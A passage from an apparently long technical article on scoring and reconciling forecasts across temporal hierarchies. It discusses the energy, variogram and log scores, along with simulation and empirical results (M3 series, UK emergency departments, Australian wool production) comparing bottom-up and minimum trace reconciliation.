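The monthly medians from this distribution may not add up to the annual median, but the monthly and annual forecasts can still be consistent. A report can print both and label them as medians. If the numbers must add up, as in a budget, the forecaster can print the means instead.

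All of these summaries depend on the quality of the joint distribution, so it makes sense to score that distribution directly. Kolassa considers such scores much less developed than scores for single quantities.

### The energy score

The energy score measures the distance between the forecast scenarios and the outcome. Let y be the vector of outcomes at all levels, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution F. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives the score as:

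$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=E\|X-y\|^{\beta}-\tfrac12\,E\|X-X'\|^{\beta}$$

The double bars mean straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The second term gives credit for spread, so uncertain forecasters have no reason to understate their uncertainty. Lower scores are better. The exponent β lies strictly between 0 and 2 and is usually 1, which makes the score for a single quantity the CRPS.

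For a point forecast with β = 1, the second term of the energy score is zero, so the score is the Euclidean distance between the forecast and the outcome. In the earlier quarterly example, with outcomes of 12, 13, 10 and 12, the squared errors of the seven base forecasts add up to 18, so their energy score is √18 = 4.24. Reconciliation reduces it to 1.95. The annual error of 3 contributes 9 of the 18, although the year is only one of the seven values.

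Larger errors count for more because the score squares them. A full hierarchy for monthly data has 28 values a year, and each level's share of the average squared distance between the outcome and the best forecast depends on how the monthly errors are related:

| Length of period | Values | Independent months | Correlation of 0.3 between all months | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 12 | 17% | 8% | 4% |
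| Two months | 6 | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| Quarter | 4 | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| Four months | 3 | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Half-year | 2 | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| Year | 1 | 17% | 34% | 37% |

For the random walk, the annual value has about eight times the weight of all twelve months together in the energy score, so a method could improve the monthly forecasts considerably and barely change the score.

These weights depend on the units. If the same forecasts are expressed as monthly averages instead of sums, the twelve months have 45% of the weight for a random walk and the year has 3%. To control the weights, the forecaster can divide the values at each level by a constant from the training data, such as the typical past error at that level. The score stays proper because the constant doesn't depend on the forecast or the test outcome. Lowering β doesn't rebalance the levels in this way, because the exponent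 applies after the distance has combined them.

The exponent does change what the score measures. At β = 2, with μ as the forecast mean and V as the sum of the forecast variances, the two terms are:

$$E\|X-y\|^2=\|\mu-y\|^2+V,\qquad \tfrac12E\|X-X'\|^2=V$$

At β = 2 the variances cancel and the score is just the squared distance between the mean and the outcome, so a forecast with the right mean gets the same score however wide or narrow it is. For a single normal quantity, doubling the correct standard deviation worsens the expected score by 16% at β = 1, by 4% at β = 1.9 and not at all at β = 2. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* notes that small exponents suit heavy-tailed data, because the average distance may not exist at larger exponents.

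Studies compute the energy score with different exponents. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) state an exponent of 0.5 in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, while *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* uses 1. Scores from the two papers would not be comparable even on the same data.

### The variogram score and dependence between months

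The variogram score compares differences between pairs of values:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

Two months with positively correlated errors tend to differ less than independent months would, and the score is sensitive to this. The order p is often 0.5. The weights w let the forecaster emphasise some pairs over others, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) explains.

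The score is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that some wrong forecasts do as well as the right one. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) warns that it cannot detect an equal bias in every component. For example, if all twelve monthly forecasts are 5 units too high, the differences between them are unchanged. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) also gives this insensitivity to equal bias as the reason the score is not strictly proper.

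Including the annual total lets the score detect this error. A coherent annual forecast would be 60 units too high, so the forecast difference between the year and January would be 55 units too large. That difference is the total for the other eleven months, so pairs that include the year mostly measure errors in the total. The forecaster may want to give them less weight when studying the dependence between months.

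The earlier example of correct months and a wrong year shows how differently the scores react to a mistake about dependence. The monthly errors are normal with a correlation of 0.3, but the forecaster assumes that they are independent. Compared with the correct joint forecast, the expected scores get worse by:

| Score | Increase |
|---|---|
| CRPS for each month | none |
| Energy score for the twelve months, β = 1 | about 0.7% |
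| Energy score for all 28 values, β = 1 | about 3% |
| Variogram score for the twelve months, p = 0.5 | 5% |
| CRPS for the year | 9% |
| 90% interval score for the year | 56% |

The energy score hardly responds to the dependence between months when it is computed only on the monthly forecasts. More generally, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports that several studies found the score too sensitive to the marginal distributions relative to the dependence between variables.

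A larger percentage increase in a score isn't necessarily easier to detect, because some scores also vary more from year to year. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, accounted for this by including error rates in a simulation study of the energy score and three variogram scores. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall.

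Scoring the annual forecast alone reveals this mistake more clearly than any of the joint scores in the table. The spread of the annual total depends directly on the correlation between months, so a temporal hierarchy already provides a simple test of dependence.

### Why the log score fails

The logarithmic score extends easily to several quantities, but it cannot fairly compare base forecasts with reconciled ones. Panagiotelis and colleagues proved that, when the data add up, it is not proper for comparing coherent and incoherent forecasts, which means an incoherent forecast can score better than the true distribution.

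The proof splits each forecast into the distribution of the shortest periods and the distribution of the gap between the levels. In the true distribution, the gap is always zero. A rival forecast has the same distribution for the shortest periods but gives the gap a narrow normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation of the gap is below 1/√(2π), about 0.40, its density at zero is above one, so the logarithm of that density is positive and improves the incoherent forecast's score.

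If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, its density at zero is 3.99 and the score improves by 1.38. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the score improves by 3.69. The data always add up, so the incoherent forecast scores better on every outcome, and a longer test would not correct the ranking. The effect also depends on the units. A gap with a standard deviation of 1 unit makes the score worse, but the same gap measured in thousands of units has a standard deviation of 0.001 and makes the score better.

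The problem arises because the two densities have different units. For two half-years and their total, a coherent forecast spreads its probability over a flat surface, so its density is per unit of area, while an incoherent forecast spreads it through three dimensions, so its density is per unit of volume.

The log score still works for comparing two coherent forecasts. Panagiotelis and colleagues show that moving from the shortest periods to the full hierarchy changes both forecasts' scores by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. The log score also remains proper at any single level, where the base and reconciled forecasts both have ordinary densities.

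The energy score is proper for comparing coherent and incoherent forecasts, but its ranking of two coherent forecasts can change with the levels included. Panagiotelis and colleagues therefore recommend calculating it over the full hierarchy. The example with correlated months supports this, since the energy score was about five times as sensitive with all 28 values as with the months alone.

### Joint scores and level-by-level scores

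A good joint score can hide a bad forecast at one level. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* includes a simulation with four series and their sums, in which the forecasting model is deliberately wrong. Minimum trace reconciliation improved the energy score, but not the forecasts of the overall total:

| | Base | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, all series | 14.0 | 13.7 |
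| CRPS, overall total | 7.15 | 7.40 |
| CRPS, middle level | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| CRPS, bottom level | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, overall total | 98.0% | 80.5% |

Someone who looked only at the energy score would probably choose the reconciled forecasts, but a manager who relies on intervals for the total would be better off with the base forecasts. The base intervals were slightly too wide, while the reconciled intervals missed nearly one outcome in five.

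In the same table, the CRPS barely improved at any level. Most of the gain in the energy score therefore probably came from better modelling of the relationship between the series, which scores computed separately for each level don't measure. The base model treated the errors of the series as independent, so it gave probability to combinations in which the parts don't add up to the total.

Forecasts can fail to add up even if every separate distribution is correct. Suppose four independent quarters each have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the year has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4. If a forecaster draws the quarters and the year separately, the difference between the drawn year and the sum of the drawn quarters has a standard deviation of 5.7. The CRPS and coverage would not detect this problem at either level. The energy score would penalise the forecast, and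 a planner who used its scenarios would find mismatches such as quarterly sales that total 38 next to annual sales of 45.

Joint scores can also rank methods differently. In one simulation by Panagiotelis and colleagues, a method that rearranges simulated values to match the dependence in past errors ranked first of eight on the variogram score and seventh on the energy score. It held both ranks for all four ways of producing the base forecasts. It did not rank first on the variogram score in any of their other simulations, so this result is little evidence of how good the method is in general.

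The energy score can also understate improvements in the tails. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* found that its heavier-tailed distribution improved the interval score much more than the CRPS or the energy score. The paper's explanation is that the CRPS and energy score average over the whole distribution. For Swiss tourism, the heavier-tailed distribution raised the average coverage of 95% intervals from 83% to 88%.

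A joint score also gives only one value per forecast origin, so including the months doesn't make up for having few years.

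## Simulated series: when the levels differ and why

In a simulation, researchers choose the process that generates the series, so they can work out the best possible forecast at each level and see how far a method falls short of it. They can also generate a thousand series, each with its own test years, which solves the shortage of annual outcomes. However, the results apply only to the processes they chose. In the simulations below, each process stays the same throughout the series, without the recessions, new competitors and changes in counting methods that affect real sales figures.

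### What annual totals leave out

Such work usually uses ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values (the autoregressive part) and past forecast errors (the moving average part), often after taking differences. Summing weakens persistence and leaves less data to learn from. It also adds moving average terms that the monthly series did not need, as Athanasopoulos and colleagues explain. But an outlier usually distorts an annual model less than a monthly one.

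A random walk shows how much information summing can discard even when there is nothing to estimate. Suppose again that each month equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change with variance σ². Changes in the annual total are partly predictable. A rise in July lifts this year's total for six months and next year's for twelve, so it adds six units to this year's change and another six to next year's. Neighbouring annual changes have a correlation of about 0.25, and the best model of the annual totals Y is:

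$$Y_j=Y_{j-1}+u_j+0.26\,u_{j-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(u_j)\approx 1080\,\sigma^2$$

Here u is the annual model's forecast error. Its standard deviation is 32.9σ, barely better than the 34σ from repeating last year's total. Adding up the best monthly forecasts gives 25.5σ, because they start from December's value. The annual model's error is therefore 29% larger, and the gap narrows for shorter periods:

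| Length of period | Extra error of the best model of totals | Skill of bottom-up over that model |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0% | 0% |
| Two months | 8% | 7% |
| Quarter | 14% | 12% |
| Four months | 18% | 15% |
| Half-year | 23% | 19% |
| Year | 29% | 22% |

Each base forecast here is the best possible given the data at its own level. The monthly skill is zero because the bottom-up method does not change the monthly forecasts.

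Economists see the same effect in monthly averages of daily prices. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulated random walks and found that the end-of-month value predicted the direction of the next monthly average's change 74% of the time. For annual totals of a monthly random walk, the December value would predict the direction of the next total's change 73% of the time. In *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series*, Snudden concludes that such series are predictable by construction and recommends estimating forecasting models with end-of-period values.

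### Why the best reconciliation can be bottom-up

In a first-order autoregression, each month carries over a fixed fraction φ of the previous month's deviation from average. Neubauer and Filzmoser proved that, for such a series, minimum trace reconciliation with the true error covariance matrix gives exactly the bottom-up forecasts, so the annual base forecast gets zero weight and the monthly forecasts do not change.

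The proof rests on the covariance between the annual error and each monthly error. This equals the covariance between the sum of the monthly errors and that same monthly error. The annual error therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{annual error}=\text{sum of monthly errors}+d,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d,\text{each monthly error})=0$$

The extra part, d, is the difference between the summed monthly forecasts and the annual forecast. For the random walk, the annual error variance of 1080σ² consists of 650σ² from the monthly errors and 430σ² from d.

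*Hierarchical forecasting* shows that minimum trace reconciliation with a full covariance matrix estimated from past errors regresses past errors in the shortest periods on past incoherence. Here the incoherence is uncorrelated with the monthly errors, so the true regression coefficients are zero. The same result follows from Li (2026), who proves in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that minimum trace reconciliation is a set of optimal averages of candidate forecasts. One candidate for March is the direct forecast, and another is the annual forecast minus the forecasts for the other eleven months. The second equals the direct forecast plus irrelevant noise, so the optimal average gives it no weight.

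The argument extends beyond first-order autoregressions. If the monthly forecasts are the best possible given the full monthly history, their errors are uncorrelated with anything calculated from that history, including the annual forecast. This requires the monthly model to be correct and the annual forecast to use no information from outside that history. A manager's annual forecast that accounts for a planned factory does not meet the second condition.

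*Hierarchical forecasting* simulates two series and their total, rather than months and years, to show how valuable outside information can be. One of the three forecasts uses a hidden driver of both series, while the other two use only the past values of their own series. Minimum trace reconciliation cut the sum of the three mean squared errors from 7.8 to 4.3, and the lowest possible value was 4.0.

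### Gains for the year and losses for the months

In practice, forecasters often use diagonal weights, which ignore the correlations on which the theorem depends. Take the random walk again, with only months and years in the hierarchy. Structural weights treat the annual forecast and the sum of the monthly forecasts as equally reliable, so half of d stays in the reconciled annual forecast and the months absorb the other half:

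| Root mean squared error, in units of σ | Months, averaged over the next year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 2.55 | 32.9 |
| Bottom-up | 2.55 | 25.5 |
| Minimum trace, structural weights | 2.69 | 27.5 |

Reconciliation improves the annual forecast by 16% but makes the monthly forecasts 6% worse. The first month's forecast worsens most, with a 32% larger error. Someone who looked only at annual skill would recommend this reconciliation, although bottom-up forecasts are better at both levels.

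Neubauer and Filzmoser found the same pattern when they simulated first-order autoregressions and summed them in blocks of four. They fitted models of the correct form to the first 75% of each series and tested them on the rest. The results below are for φ above 0.5, with series long enough to supply 20, 50 or 100 totals. They show changes in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts:

| Method | Totals: 20 | 50 | 100 | Single periods: 20 | 50 | 100 |
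|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −11% | −14% | −17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum trace, full estimated covariance | −6% | −13% | −15% | +17% | +4% | +2% |
| Minimum trace, filtered correlations | −4% | −13% | −15% | +12% | +3% | +2% |
| Equal variance for every forecast | −8% | −6% | −6% | +16% | +11% | +10% |

These are squared errors, so a cut of 17% corresponds to about 9% in root mean squared error. The full covariance matrix for this small hierarchy has 15 distinct entries, and a series with 20 totals provides only 15 sets of training errors to estimate them. Errors in these estimates make the single-period forecasts worse, but less so as the series gets longer. With 100 totals and φ = 0.8, the estimated matrix gave the direct forecast of the total an average weight of 0.12, compared with zero in theory.

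Theory and simulation agree closely. If the parameters were known, bottom-up would cut the mean squared error of the totals by 10% at φ = 0.6 and by 23% at φ = 0.9, which is consistent with the simulated cut of 17% for the whole group. With equal variances and φ = 0.8, the same calculation gives a cut of 6.5% for the totals and an increase of 9.6% for single periods, compared with 6% and 10% in the simulation with 100 totals.

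The benefit of adding up was smaller for other values of φ. With 100 totals, it was 4% for φ between −0.5 and 0.5 and 9% for φ of −0.5 or below. *The Granularity Paradox* cites earlier work in which summing loses more information when the original series has negative autocorrelation. The calculation for a four-period total from a first-order autoregression gives the opposite result. The best model of the totals alone has a mean squared error 22% higher than that of the bottom-up forecast at φ = 0.8, but only 8% higher at φ = −0.8.

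Anyone choosing a method by its results on the training data would have chosen the wrong one. With 20 totals and φ above 0.5, the full covariance matrix appeared to improve the single-period forecasts by 8%, while bottom-up appeared to make the totals 3% worse. Both results reversed on the test data. Neubauer and Filzmoser found a similar reversal for more complex models with up to two autoregressive and two moving average terms.

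### From a known model to an automatic choice

The theorem assumes that the monthly model is right. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested what happens as that assumption weakens. They took a seasonal ARIMA model with steady growth, which earlier researchers had fitted to 252 months of Belgian public deficit data, and worked out the equivalent model at each level. They then simulated 1,000 series for each of four lengths, from 4 to 40 years, and produced base forecasts in four ways:

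1. They used the true model at each level, with known parameters.
2. They used the true form of the model and estimated its parameters.
3. They let a program choose an ARIMA model at each level.
4. They let a program choose an exponential smoothing model. This family bases forecasts on weighted averages of past data, and it contains no equivalent of the true process except at the annual level.

They reconciled each set of forecasts by bottom-up and by minimum trace with series variance weights, called "weighted" below. These are the changes in the annual root mean squared error relative to the annual base forecasts:

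| Base forecasts | Reconciliation | 4 years | 12 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | Bottom-up | −0.7% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| | Weighted | −0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Estimated parameters | Bottom-up | −5.3% | −9.5% | −7.1% | −3.4% |
| | Weighted | −4.3% | −7.9% | −6.1% | −3.3% |
| Automatic ARIMA | Bottom-up | −64.2% | −1.2% | +5.9% | +27.9% |
| | Weighted | −66.2% | −5.1% | −2.6% | −0.4% |
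| Automatic exponential smoothing | Bottom-up | −20.9% | +69.1% | +101.6% | +150.4% |
| | Weighted | −24.7% | +1.6% | +0.5% | −1.8% |

When the model is known, neither method gains anything beyond small effects of starting values in short series. The random walk gave a gain of 22% under the same ideal conditions, so the gain depends on the process. In the Belgian model, each month's forecast is based mainly on the same month of the previous year, and the annual totals already contain most of that information. Based on the published parameters, the best annual model's error should be only about 0.3% larger than that of the summed monthly forecasts.

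Bottom-up forecasting has an advantage when the parameters are estimated, because a monthly model has twelve times as many observations as an annual one. Weighted reconciliation gains slightly less because it still uses the less precise forecasts from the higher levels. It also makes the monthly forecasts up to 1% worse. Another option is to estimate the monthly model, derive the annual model from it and apply the derived model to the annual totals. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012) finds that this method sometimes beats forecasts based only on the more frequent data.

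Automatic selection reverses the ranking in longer series. With only four annual totals, the annual model is so poor that either method improves greatly on it. With 12 years or more, the annual model can pick up a trend that the monthly models often miss, and summing the monthly forecasts accumulates the error from the missed trend.

### The same missed trend at six levels

The exponential smoothing results for 40-year series show how differently one mistake can affect each level. Suppose a missed trend puts every monthly forecast 0.66 units too low, and the remaining monthly errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A miss of this size was chosen so that removing it would cut the monthly error by 17%, the cut that weighted reconciliation achieved. The last column shows how much the miss would raise the error at each level:

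| Length of period | Bottom-up, simulated | Weighted, simulated | Effect of a constant miss, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0% | −17% | +20% |
| Two months | +33% | −9% | +37% |
| Quarter | +55% | −6% | +52% |
| Four months | +73% | −4% | +66% |
| Half-year | +105% | −1% | +90% |
| Year | +150% | −2% | +150% |

The simulated bottom-up figure for months is zero by definition, because the bottom-up monthly forecast is the monthly base forecast. At the other levels, this simple calculation comes close to the simulated results. From months to years, a constant bias grows by a factor of 12, while the standard deviation of the independent errors grows by a factor of only 3.5. A bias with a moderate effect on the monthly scores can therefore dominate the annual ones.

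Weighted reconciliation barely changes the annual forecasts here and uses them to correct the monthly ones. Its skill is large at the monthly level and close to zero at the annual level, because the annual base forecasts were already good.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues forecast one year ahead from 4 years of data but ten years ahead from 40 years, which makes the effect of more data hard to separate from the effect of a longer horizon. A missed trend causes larger errors further into the future, so the rise from 69% to 150% does not show that bottom-up gets worse just because the series is longer. A forecaster with 40 years of data who needs only next year's total could lose much less accuracy by using bottom-up.

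The results also depend on the process being simulated. In another simulation, Athanasopoulos and colleagues generated series with a more erratic trend, which is harder to identify from the annual totals. With 40 years of data and automatic exponential smoothing, bottom-up now cut the annual error by 6%, and weighted reconciliation cut it by 10%. With automatic ARIMA models, bottom-up raised the error by 6% and weighted reconciliation cut it by 1%.

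### Which modelling mistakes matter

Neubauer and Filzmoser also deliberately fitted wrong models. The true process had one autoregressive and one moving average term, both strong, and the fitted models had between zero and two of each. Leaving out the autoregressive term made bottom-up forecasts much worse. Using the wrong number of moving average terms had little effect. Adding an unnecessary autoregressive term also had little effect, probably because the program estimated it as close to zero. Using the wrong model for the totals mattered much less than using the wrong one for the single periods.

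Bottom-up still did well when Neubauer and Filzmoser used a program to choose the models for first-order autoregressions. With φ above 0.5, it cut the mean squared error of the totals by 5% with 20 totals and by 13% with 100. Their simulated series had no trend or seasonal pattern, which helps explain the contrast with the 150% increase in the Belgian simulation. The program could pick too simple a model, but there was no steady growth to miss, and missing growth is the mistake that bottom-up magnifies most.

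Both sets of simulations therefore support the rule that bottom-up is hard to beat when the monthly model captures the main features of the series, and that reconciliation across levels is safer when the model may miss them. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites a similar finding that using several aggregation levels typically improves accuracy even though it is suboptimal in theory.

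### Errors one step ahead and the width of annual forecasts

For predictive distributions, the forecaster also needs to know how errors within the same year are related. Girolimetto and colleagues simulated two half-yearly series and their total, and forecast all three by half-year and by year. Each of the two series was a second-order autoregression, depending on its previous two values. They repeated the experiment 500 times with 500 years of data each time, so a shortage of data had almost no effect on the results.

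They estimated the covariance matrix both from past one-step errors (one-step residuals) and from the errors several steps ahead that they recommend (multi-step residuals). Here the second half-year is two steps ahead. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the unpredictable shocks in the two half-years, the forecast errors for the first simulated series are:

$$e_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad e_2=\varepsilon_2+1.34\,\varepsilon_1$$

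A shock in the first half-year thus carries over into the second, but one-step residuals contain only the separate shocks. For this series, an estimate of the annual error's standard deviation based on those residuals would be 44% too small, and a 90% interval for the year would cover only 64% of outcomes, even with unlimited data.

Girolimetto and colleagues measured the distance between each estimated covariance matrix and the true one by squaring the differences between their entries, adding them up and taking the square root. They also compared the CRPS with that of base forecasts whose distributions came from resampling whole years of past errors. For bottom-up forecasts, the results were:

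| | One-step residuals | Multi-step residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true covariance matrix | 21.8 | 2.2 |
| CRPS relative to base, half-years | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| CRPS relative to base, years | 0.869 | 0.830 |

Multi-step residuals reduced the distance by 90% but the annual CRPS by less than 5%. As in the earlier example of correct months and a wrong year, the CRPS changes only a little when the distribution has the wrong width. The energy score gave nearly the same result, so intervals that were far too narrow could go unnoticed in a study that reported only these two scores.

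The 17% annual gain with multi-step residuals comes mostly from summing over time. Bottom-up leaves the half-yearly forecasts of the two original series unchanged, so the 2.4% half-yearly gain must come almost entirely from the forecasts of their total. Resampling whole years of errors worked about as well as multi-step residuals because it keeps the two half-years of each simulated path together. Its relative annual CRPS for bottom-up was 0.831.

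More elaborate reconciliation did not meaningfully outperform bottom-up. One version, which estimated correlations only from the half-yearly errors, improved the annual CRPS by 10% but worsened the half-yearly CRPS by 5%. Girolimetto and colleagues attribute bottom-up's success to good half-yearly base forecasts, which the less accurate forecasts at higher levels could not improve. They also warn that results from so much data may understate the value of simpler covariance estimates. With 20 years of data instead of 500, multi-step residuals would still include the link between the two half-years, but the estimate of its strength would be much less precise.

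## Experiments on continuous real series

The best possible forecast for a real series is unknown, so researchers can only compare a forecast with other forecasts, usually the base forecast at the same level. The studies in this section use series whose values are large enough to treat as continuous, such as industrial production, visitor nights and wind power.

### Monthly series from the M3 competition

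Athanasopoulos and colleagues published the main test of point forecasts in 2015. They forecast the 1,428 monthly M3 series at six levels, using automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA models, and then reconciled the results. They report two measures. For the relative absolute error, they divided each method's mean absolute error on a series by that of the base forecast, then took the geometric mean over all series. For MASE, they took the ordinary mean over series before comparing methods. With exponential smoothing, the changes from the base forecasts were:

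| Length of period | Relative error: bottom-up | Relative error: structural weights | Base MASE | MASE: bottom-up | MASE: structural weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | −19.6% | −25.1% | 1.1 | −12.1% | −18.5% |
| Half-year | +0.6% | −5.4% | 1.0 | 0.0% | −6.9% |
| Four months | +2.0% | −3.0% | 0.9 | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| Quarter | +2.4% | −2.8% | 0.9 | +3.2% | −3.4% |
| Two months | +0.7% | −4.3% | 0.9 | +2.7% | −3.7% |
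| Month | 0.0% | −3.9% | 0.9 | 0.0% | −5.0% |

Structural weights did better than either kind of variance weights at every level, although they ignore how accurate each model was in the past.

The annual gain is large mainly because the annual base forecasts were weak. The ARIMA base forecasts had an annual MASE of 1.3, compared with 1.1 for the other set, and structural weights reduced it by 30.2%, compared with 18.5%. Both sets of reconciled annual forecasts therefore have a MASE of about 0.9, and ARIMA shows more skill only because its base forecasts were worse.

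After reconciliation, the monthly MASE is also about 0.9. The denominators did not change, so most of the original gap between the annual and monthly scores came from annual forecasts that could have been better.

Bottom-up forecasts used no annual model, yet they achieved about two-thirds of the annual improvement in MASE. At the quarterly level they were worse than the base forecasts. Athanasopoulos and colleagues explain that the monthly models often missed trends, which were easier to find in data aggregated over longer periods. The annual models had too little data to take full advantage of this, while the quarterly models had four times as much.

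The forecast horizon may explain part of the contrast. The annual score covers only the first 12 months after the forecast origin, but the quarterly score covers 18. A missed trend causes the largest errors in the last six months, which the annual score leaves out. Scoring every level on only the first 12 months would separate the two explanations.

Each monthly series supplied only one annual outcome, but there are 1,428 series. If two equally accurate methods had unrelated, normally distributed errors, the relative annual error over that many independent series would have a standard error of about 4%. A 25% reduction in error is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

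The two measures give different annual gains because they weight the series differently. If reconciliation cuts the error on one series from 10 to 1 and raises it on another from 100 to 109, with equal MASE denominators, the average MASE does not change, but the geometric mean of the relative errors falls by 67%. In the M3 data, the largest annual errors appear to have shrunk by a smaller proportion than the rest. For monthly forecasts the order reverses, and MASE falls by 5.0% while relative error falls by 3.9%.

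Athanasopoulos and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the original competition entries, using the symmetric percentage error that divides by the average of forecast and outcome. Their best monthly result was 13.61%, slightly better than the 13.85% of the competition's best entry, the Theta method. On the quarterly series, reconciliation improved the base forecasts, but the best result was 9.70%, still worse than Theta's 8.96%.

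### Quarterly M3 series and a change of sign

The same study includes 756 quarterly M3 series, with the last eight quarters held back. None of these series covers more than 18 years, so the annual models were fitted to at most 16 totals. Bottom-up forecasts did better here than on the monthly data. With exponential smoothing, they cut MASE by 14.6% for years and 6.8% for half-years, probably because the quarterly models captured trends that the monthly models missed.

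With ARIMA models and structural weights, the half-yearly relative error rose by 2.5% while the half-yearly MASE fell by 1.6%. However, the two measures cover different horizons:

| Length of period | Relative error: periods scored | Structural weights | Series variance weights | MASE: periods scored | Structural weights | Series variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | −22.8% | −28.0% | 2 | −19.7% | −22.1% |
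| Half-year | 3 | +2.5% | −4.4% | 4 | −1.6% | −4.5% |
| Quarter | 6 | +5.5% | −1.1% | 8 | +1.5% | −1.4% |

The relative error covers forecasts up to 18 months ahead, while MASE covers forecasts up to 24 months ahead. If structural weights help most with distant forecasts, the longer horizon could change the sign of their measured effect.

The way errors are averaged could also change the result. Structural weights can spoil a very good quarterly forecast by pulling it towards a poor annual one. Raising a tiny error to a moderate one adds little to the average MASE but a lot to the geometric mean. Variance weights protect accurate forecasts better, and with them the two measures nearly agree below the annual level. Finding out which explanation is right would require calculating both measures over the same periods.

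The best weights also differ between the two datasets. Structural weights ranked first in all the monthly results, but they were worse than bottom-up at every level on the quarterly ARIMA forecasts. A forecaster who has past errors has reason to try both.

### Emergency departments

Athanasopoulos and colleagues also studied 13 weekly series from accident and emergency departments in the UK, which count attendances, admissions and long waits. Managers need forecasts a month ahead for staffing, three months ahead for procurement and a year ahead for training. The data run from November 2010 to June 2015, with the last 52 weeks held back. Automatic ARIMA models supplied the base forecasts, and series variance weights reconciled them:

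| Forecast | Base MASE | Reconciled MASE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the next year | 3.4 | 1.9 | −42.9% |
| Each week, 1 to 52 weeks ahead | 2.0 | 1.9 | −5.0% |
| Week, 13 weeks ahead | 2.3 | 1.9 | −16.2% |
| Week, 4 weeks ahead | 1.9 | 1.5 | −18.6% |
| Week, 1 week ahead | 1.6 | 1.3 | −17.2% |

The 43% cut is the largest annual gain in the study, but it has the weakest evidence. The training data contain only three full 52-week totals. For total emergency admissions, the annual model detected no trend and forecast a flat line, while the models for shorter periods detected one. Almost any method that used the weekly data would have improved on the flat forecast.

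There are also only 13 annual outcomes. They all come from the same year, and some series are totals of others, so one busy winter would affect most of them. The gains of 16% to 19% for weekly forecasts up to 13 weeks ahead are more convincing because they were tested from 40 forecast origins, although these origins also lie within one year.

Neubauer and Filzmoser returned to this dataset in 2024 with a narrower test. They used one series, total attendances, removed its seasonal pattern and summed the weeks in blocks of four. They fitted ARIMA models to 41 blocks and tested them on the remaining 11. The changes in mean squared error on the test data were:

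| Method | Four-week totals | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −9% | 0% |
| Minimum trace, full estimated covariance | +3% | +10% |
| Minimum trace, filtered correlations | −7% | +1% |
| Equal variance for every forecast | −2% | +4% |

This matches their simulations, where adding up improved the forecasts for the totals and estimating many correlations made the forecasts for single periods worse. On the training data, bottom-up had looked like the worst choice, with an error for the totals 8% above the base. But a 9% cut in squared error is only about a 4% cut in root mean squared error, and 11 totals are too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

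The result also depends on Neubauer and Filzmoser's base model for the four-week totals. An automatic program would have forecast a constant, but they used the form derived theoretically from the weekly model because it fitted almost as well. A different base model would have changed every figure in the first column but not the bottom-up forecasts.

### Wool production and five other datasets

Neubauer and Filzmoser's other detailed example shows how badly bottom-up forecasting can fail. They took Australia's quarterly production of woollen yarn from 1965 to 1993, fitted ARIMA models to the first 23 years and tested them on the last six. The base errors below are in squared units of 100 tonnes:

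| Length of period | Base mean squared error | Bottom-up | Full estimated covariance | Filtered correlations | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 131.8 | +123% | +151% | +52% | +11% |
| Half-year | 38.0 | +111% | +130% | +42% | +7% |
| Quarter | 23.5 | 0% | +6% | −29% | −42% |

Bottom-up forecasting raised the annual root mean squared error from about 1,150 tonnes to 1,710. In the published figures, the squared error of the summed annual forecast is 12.5 times the average squared error of a quarter. The ratio would be four if the quarterly errors were unrelated and 16 if they were identical. A ratio of 12.5 implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between the quarterly errors, counting any shared bias as correlation, and the half-yearly figures give the same value. The quarterly forecasts were therefore mostly too high or too low for whole years at a time. Adding them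 up preserved this shared error, which the annual model partly avoided.

Treating all forecasts as equally reliable gave almost the opposite result. It cut the quarterly squared error by 42% but raised the annual one by 11%, because it used the better annual forecast to correct the quarterly ones. These opposite changes are hard to see in an average over the levels. The sum of the three mean squared errors rose by 4%, since the annual error makes up about two-thirds of the base total and its increase outweighs the quarterly improvement.

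There was no sign of this problem in the training data, where bottom-up raised the annual error by only 5% and the full covariance matrix cut it by 20%. But six years is a small test. If two equally accurate methods had independent normal errors, a given one would have at least 2.2 times the other's squared error in about 18% of six-year tests. Errors on the same six outcomes are usually correlated, which makes such a gap less likely, but one series is not enough to estimate how often bottom-up fails.

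Neubauer and Filzmoser then applied the same methods to five larger datasets, each with two levels. They report only the change in total squared error over both levels, averaged after trimming the extreme series:

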